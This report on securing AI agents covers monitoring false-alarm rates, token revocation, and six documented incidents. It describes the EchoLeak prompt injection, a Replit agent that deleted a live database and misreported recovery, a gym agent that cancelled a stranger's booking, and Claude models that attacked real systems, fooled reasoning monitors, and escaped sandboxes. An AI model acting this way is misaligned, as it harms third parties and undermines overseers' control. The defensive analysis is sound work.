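A language model can monitor an agent without a baseline by comparing its actions with the user's request. For instance, it might flag an agent that opened a file of passwords when the user had asked for a summary of a support ticket. Such monitors miss some harmful behaviour, and they need access to the user's prompts.

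### A thousand alerts for ten real cases

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a large company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is:

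9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours, or a full day's work for ten or eleven people. Perfect detection would catch only one more real case every ten days. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 alerts a day.

Another AI agent could review the alerts first. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested one on 794 security alerts, and it recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. Experienced human analysts typically recognise 85–90% and reject 70–80%, according to operational data the paper cites. At the agent's rates, the large company would be left with about 275 alerts, of which nine or ten would be real. This is a rough guide, because the test covered incidents such as password guessing and misconfigured systems, not agents' tool calls.

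The numbers also depend on what the company monitors. Dana's agent makes about twenty payments a week. A rule that flags every payment to a new account might produce one or two alerts a month, few enough that somebody could phone the supplier each time.

### Detection rates in real use

Anthropic has published error rates for an early version of the classifier that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those:

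| | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 | Harmful actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless calls came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The harmful actions were real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. The second stage removed most false alarms but let more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Dana's instruction to pay the week's invoices could cause the same error.

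At a million calls a day, a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 false alarms. That is tolerable in this system because the classifier blocks the call and the agent tries something else. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The same rate would be far too high for a monitor that sends every alert to an analyst.

The best evidence from a large company comes from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that had run there for over ten months, covering more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Once an hour, a program on each computer collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls from coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code. One model screens every session and passes suspicious ones to a second, which can look up the company's policies, known attack methods and the source code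 of the tools involved.

Human analysts found that 34% of the resulting alerts were real problems. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly tests by Uber's security staff, and 49% were false alarms. The false alarms came largely from complicated sessions, such as those analysing large codebases.

These figures are much better than the 1% in the worked example, partly because the most common real problem was not rare. ADR found hundreds of cases in which employees and their agents exposed passwords and keys to outside services. The figures don't measure what ADR missed, since analysts labelled only the sessions it flagged.

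On a separate benchmark, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. Three competing systems each caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. ADR did worst on attacks that misused or exceeded an agent's permissions, catching one of five. Without access to the tools' source code, its overall detection rate fell to 57%.

The system raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks, but its true false alarm rate could still be high enough to matter in deployment. If the rate were 0.5%, the system would have about a 27% chance of completing 260 harmless tasks without a false alarm, and it would raise about 50 false alarms a day at 10,000 harmless sessions a day.

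ADR also often detected exposed passwords only after they had left the company, so Uber added a simple pattern check that runs before a prompt is sent and can block it. Of 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. The check works because passwords and keys often have a recognisable format, unlike a false change of bank details.

### The privacy cost of recording prompts

ADR needs access to users' prompts so that it can compare what an agent did with what its user wanted. But prompts can contain customers' details, confidential plans and remarks about colleagues. If Dana asks the agent to reschedule some payments because of a medical appointment, the security team may have a record of the appointment. A store of everyone's prompts is also an attractive target for attackers.

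Uber keeps this data for 13 months. Li, Hu and colleagues report that only security staff can see it, that software removes passwords and keys where possible, and that the company's legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before launch. They don't report what employees thought of the system.

OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of each decision while minimising the content. However, a company can remove too much content. If it stored only the names of a payment's parameters, as Oswal and Cadeddu do for undefined actions, the record would show that the payment had an account number but not which one.

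A reasonable compromise for Dana's company would be to keep the full arguments of every payment and a reference to the email, but delete ordinary prompts after a few weeks. However, an investigator who discovers a fraud months later may then be unable to see what Dana asked for.

Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the company can store prompts separately and put only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete a prompt and still verify the rest of the log. Each hash should include a secret random value, because otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it.

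### Revoking a token before it expires

When the company finds a problem, it may need to withdraw authority it has already granted. Many services check an access token by its signature and expiry time, without contacting the authorisation server that issued it. This is fast, but it means the server cannot cancel the token before it expires. API Evangelist gives the example of a user who is dismissed forty minutes into a token's one-hour life, which leaves the token valid for another twenty minutes.

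Short expiry limits the problem. If a token lasts five minutes, the company can refuse to renew it and wait.

Shared security signals can shorten the wait before systems learn of a change. One system sends a signed message about the change to the others that need to know. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for events such as a revoked session, a changed credential, a device that no longer meets the company's rules, and a change in risk level between low, medium and high.

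If the company ended the agent's session at 14:12, its authorisation server might send the payment system a message like this, shortened here:

```
{
  "iss":    "company-login",
  "aud":    "payment-system",
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "session-7731" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "event_timestamp": 1796393520
    }
  }
}
```

The payment system must then find and refuse any tokens that belong to session 7731. According to API Evangelist, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues makes subscribing to such signals optional but requires participants to stop using stored tokens once they learn of a revocation.

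The profile covers "human or robotic users", but none of its events is specific to an agent's task. If Dana's agent is working on two tasks in one session, revoking the session stops both. The company could give each task its own session to avoid this.

Products from different vendors may also support different events. The OpenID Foundation is preparing minimum requirements, and the July draft of its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for session revocation, credential changes and device compliance. In September, the working group decided to revise the draft and restart its review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

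### A token that outlives its task

OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Suppose the invoice agent sends its payments to a scheduling server, which has its own token for the payment system and submits payments in batches:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:10 | The authorisation server issues the scheduling server a token that is valid until 14:15 |
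| 14:11 | The invoice agent sends it the payment to the attacker's account |
| 14:12 | A monitor raises an alert, and an administrator stops the invoice agent |
| 14:13 | The scheduling server submits the payment, and the payment system accepts the token |
| 14:15 | The token expires |

The administrator stopped the agent in time, but the payment went through because the scheduling server still had a valid token. A revocation message covering both the agent's token and the scheduling server's would have prevented this if it had reached the payment system by 14:13.

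Revoking that token without stopping the agent would also be insufficient. The payment would fail, but the agent could keep reading the mailbox with another token and perhaps send the payment by a different route. If the bank had already accepted the transfer, revocation would not bring the money back.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch before authorising each action, so a stopped agent loses access at its next request even if its credential is still valid. In this example, the scheduling server makes the final request under its own identity. The kill switch would block the payment only if the system knew that the request came from the invoice agent's task.

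This assumes that someone notices the problem within minutes. A monitor that collects data once an hour, as Uber's does, would often detect the attack only after a five-minute token had expired. Revocation could then prevent further payments but not the first one.

Automatic revocation is faster, but if only 1% of alerts are real, revoking access after every alert would interrupt about a thousand legitimate tasks a day at the large company. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow measures that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or unclear incidents to human judgement. For Dana's company, one such measure would be to hold any payment that triggers an alert and let the others continue. After a real attack, somebody would also have to search the scheduling server for other payments from the same task and ask the bank to recall any already sent.

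## Documented failures tested against the controls

The payment to Dana's attacker is an invented case, and it may make some controls look better or worse than they are. This section therefore tests the controls against six documented cases from 2025 and 2026. In one, an attacker stole a chatbot's credentials. In another, researchers showed that an email could make an office assistant leak files. In the other four, agents did damage that no one intended.

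### A chatbot's stolen tokens

The software firm Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, the service where they keep sales and support records, and OAuth tokens gave the chatbot access. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen copies of those tokens to take the customers' data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

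The attacker had first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub and then into Drift's cloud environment, where the tokens were, according to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. One victim, the network and security company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline (in UTC):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential |
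| 13 August, 19:33 | The attacker starts taking data from support cases |
| 14 August | The attacker studies how the support team works and how many requests Salesforce allows |
| 17 August, 11:11 | The attacker exports the text of the support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
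| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its customers |

Revocation worked, but it came three days after the bulk export. An alert about the first login would have given Cloudflare 21 hours to act before the attacker took any customer data, and more than four days before the bulk export.

Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attacker mainly wanted such credentials. The attacker deleted the export job to hide the theft, but the logs survived, and Cloudflare used them to reconstruct what had happened.

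Anyone with the stolen credential could list every type of record in Cloudflare's account and export the text of every support case. A chatbot that answers website visitors probably needs to open cases, but it's hard to see why it would need to export them all. Cloudflare now recommends giving such integrations the least access they need, restricting the network addresses they can connect from, and watching for large exports and unfamiliar logins.

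Tying the tokens to keys might have prevented the theft, but only if Salesloft had stored the keys apart from the tokens. When CyberScoop covered Salesloft's statement, the company had not explained how the attacker reached the cloud environment or why Salesloft stored the tokens there. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have been enough, because the attacker also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

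Drift's language model played no part in the attack. An attacker could have done the same with tokens from a calendar or mailing-list tool, and ordinary zero trust already has remedies for this kind of attack.

### An email that could have leaked files

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. The security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker would send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email together with internal documents. The instructions would get Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would then load the image and send the details to the attacker without anyone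 clicking anything.

Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. Both were genuine and had permission to open the files, so no identity check would have failed.

Microsoft had three defences that should have helped:

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a normal request to a colleague |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It did not recognise one way of writing a link |
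| A rule that images may load only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service would fetch material from other addresses on request |

In the last failure, EchoLeak, data leaves through an approved destination, which a network limit can't easily stop. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) identifies the lethal trifecta in EchoLeak and describes it as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products.

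Information-flow labels would have stopped the attack. The email came from outside and the documents were confidential, so a policy could have blocked any answer containing a link that was influenced by the email and carried the documents' contents. Narrower read access would only have reduced the amount of data at risk, and a search assistant that can't see most files isn't much use. Reddy and Gujral also suggest putting tags around outside text and instructing the model not to obey anything inside them. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it relies on the model to follow the instruction.

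Nobody seems to have lost data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before Aim published its findings in June, and said no attacker had used it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. That slightly overstates the case, because the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations.

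The employee would have had trouble noticing, though, because the email told Copilot not to mention it. At most, they would have seen a broken image.

### A deleted database and a lost place in a queue

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. With no attacker involved, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

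Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", a period in which nobody may change the software, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters and says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze at the time. The agent also had direct access to the live data, because the platform used one database for both development and customers.

The agent used access that the platform had given it, under a legitimate account, so identity checks had nothing to detect. Either a separate development database or a rule blocking deletions during the freeze would have prevented the loss. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable", and announced that the platform would automatically separate development and production databases. Replit also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the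 agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

Lemkin recovered the data by restoring an earlier version. The agent had told Lemkin this wouldn't work, which is a good reason to keep recovery instructions outside the agent.

The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in August 2026 that a man named Andrew had asked an agent to book a popular gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. It found that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. It then cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third.

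The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's messages, which explain how this was possible:

| Operation | Did the gym's system check whose booking it was? |
|---|---|
| Make a reservation | Yes |
| Join a waiting list | Yes |
| Cancel a reservation | No |

When Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation, it couldn't, because adding the stranger back required an operation that the system did check.

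The gym's system authenticated the customer correctly but didn't check what that customer was authorised to do. Andrew could also have prevented the cancellation with a permission list that allowed the agent only to make reservations and join waiting lists. If the list had also allowed cancellations, in case his plans changed, it would have needed to limit them to his own bookings.

People disagree about how far the agent went on its own. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had in effect requested a workaround when he asked whether the agent could move him to first place. But according to ABC, the agent had made the cancellation before he asked. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treated the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. It advised individuals to review what their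 agents do, especially where other people's bookings or accounts are involved.

This is the least certain of the six cases. The public evidence is mainly Andrew's account and the agent's messages, and the gym's software company would not discuss the incident. ASD relied on ABC's report. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 30 April but qualifies its account with "reportedly".

### Agents that left their tests

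Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three failures. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's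 systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs in July but found this incident only in August, among runs that it had overlooked.

The models had no authority over these outside systems and got in mostly through weak passwords and services that required no login. Stronger authentication at the victims would have stopped at least some of the attacks. Isolation would have been a more reliable control. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if its partner's test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

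In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models had believed the targets were simulated, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to hints that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the prompts had specified which systems were off limits.

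Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event failed to flag Mythos 5, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which misled the monitors too. Companies that plan to supervise agents by reading their explanations face the same risk. Each run included about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a slow monitor that judged the actions correctly could have interrupted it.

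In November, WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software to other businesses, published an account of a breach of its own systems. *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports that a security researcher's agent had escaped its test environment and got into an internal tool that WorkOS staff use to look up customers. The agent took contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations. The researcher later came forward and confirmed deleting the data, and an outside forensics firm verified that the researcher's agent was responsible.

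WorkOS found four gaps:

- The tool was open to the internet.
- It accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development.
- It had no limit on the rate of requests, so the agent could extract records in bulk.
- Monitoring missed the first access on 25 October, and an employee noticed unusual activity only on 30 October, after the bulk retrieval had ended.

The first two gaps let the agent in, and the others increased the loss. The tool also combined data from several systems, so one weak credential exposed the data from all of them. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger controls, but not this one.

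### Six incidents against the controls

The table shows the estimated effect of each control if the company best placed to apply it had done so. "Prevent" means the harm would not have occurred in the way it did. "Limit" means there would have been less harm. "Record" means the control would only have helped people investigate.

| Incident | Identity and credentials | Least privilege | Check on each call | Data-flow labels | Isolation and network limits | Monitoring and revocation |
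|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | Might prevent | Limit | Limit | No effect | Might prevent | Limit |
| EchoLeak | No effect | Limit | No effect | Prevent | Prevent, if no approved address forwards data | Record |
| Replit database | No effect | Prevent | Prevent | No effect | Prevent | Record |
| Gym booking | No effect | Prevent | Prevent | No effect | No effect | Record |
| Claude tests | Might prevent | Limit | Might prevent | No effect | Prevent | Limit |
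| WorkOS | Prevent | Limit | Limit | No effect | Prevent | Limit |

Identity controls matter where someone or something got in with a credential it should not have had, or without needing one, as in Drift, WorkOS and at least part of the Claude tests. They would not have helped in EchoLeak, Replit or the gym, where the agent was working for its real user under a legitimate account. Better certificates would have produced a more accurate record of who deleted the Replit database, but would not have prevented the deletion.

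Least privilege would have helped in every case but prevented only two of the failures. In those two, the agent could do its job without the dangerous operation. Copilot could not, because its job is to read widely.

Isolation looks like the most effective control in this comparison, but the comparison may overstate its effectiveness because sandboxes also fail. The WorkOS incident started when an agent escaped from a sandbox. OpenAI also disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its own review after that disclosure.

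Data-flow labels matter in only one row, because only EchoLeak involved hostile text. That isn't a reason for companies to skip them, because the one attacker in these six cases who set out to do damage could use stolen tokens and didn't need prompt injection.

Several of these companies already had the right control but had left a gap in it. The gym checked two operations but not the third. WorkOS had secured most of its tools, but not all. Microsoft restricted where images could come from but approved a service that would fetch them from anywhere. In the Replit case and the Claude tests, by contrast, a sentence in a prompt was used instead of a control. No software enforced "Don't change anything" or "you have no internet access."

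Detection was poor throughout. Cloudflare heard about the theft from its suppliers, and WorkOS depended on an attentive employee. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

### Hindsight and missing cases

The table's estimates rely on hindsight. Once the route of an attack is known, it's easy to name a control that would have blocked it, but an attacker who met that control might have tried another route. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, the attacker, who had already broken into Drift's cloud environment, might have sent the requests from there. The estimates are more reliable for Replit and the gym, where nobody was trying to get around the controls.

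Six cases also can't show how common each kind of failure is. Somebody chose to publish each one in detail, which favours large technology companies and striking stories. An accounts department that paid a few thousand euros to the wrong account might tell only its bank.

Some failures go unreported because nobody knows about them. Anthropic found its first three incidents because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. A successful prompt injection would be particularly easy to miss, since the agent's actions can look like normal work. None of the six cases is a confirmed theft by prompt injection. It's hard to tell how much this is because such thefts are rare and how much because victims don't recognise them.

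The accounts also come from companies with a stake in the subject. Cloudflare and WorkOS sell security products, and Anthropic assessed its own models and monitors. Much of what they published embarrasses them, which makes it more believable. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the records for a separate investigation.

### How many companies use these controls

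Incidents show what can go wrong at a company without the controls, but not how many companies lack them. A useful survey would report how many companies give each agent its own identity, how many let agents share keys, what they log, and how quickly they can revoke access.

*Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, a post by the industry group Identity Defined Security Alliance, cites a 2026 report on agent identity which found that more than two-thirds of organisations suspect that agents have already accessed data beyond their intended scope. The figure is vague, and the post doesn't give the number of organisations, how they were chosen, who paid for the survey, or how the question was worded. The post uses the figure to promote "runtime authority", an approach in which every agent has to work through a gateway that checks its actions.

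Even a well-run survey would have trouble with that question. Suspected cases are different from confirmed ones, and a company with good logs may look worse than one that keeps none because it discovers more cases. "Intended scope" could also mean either the permissions an administrator granted or the task a user had in mind. An agent can exceed its permissions only if a control fails, but it can go beyond the task while staying within them, as the Replit agent did when it ignored the code freeze.

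The post also says that many organisations still rely on fixed keys and stored credentials, and that in many environments audit records can't be used to trace an action to the person who requested it. Both claims are plausible, but the post gives no numbers for either.

Where direct measurements exist, they are better evidence than managers' answers. Zhou and colleagues scanned public MCP servers and found that about 40% required no authentication. But a scan from outside can't show whether a company's agents share a key or whether anyone reads its logs.

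The incident reports give a few hints about individual companies. Cloudflare began replacing the secrets used by its outside integrations every week only after the Drift theft, and it warns that logs of communication between different suppliers' software can be hard to obtain. WorkOS could truthfully have told a survey in September that most of its internal tools had strong controls. It would have been more useful to ask how many tools lacked them and whether any of those tools held customer data.
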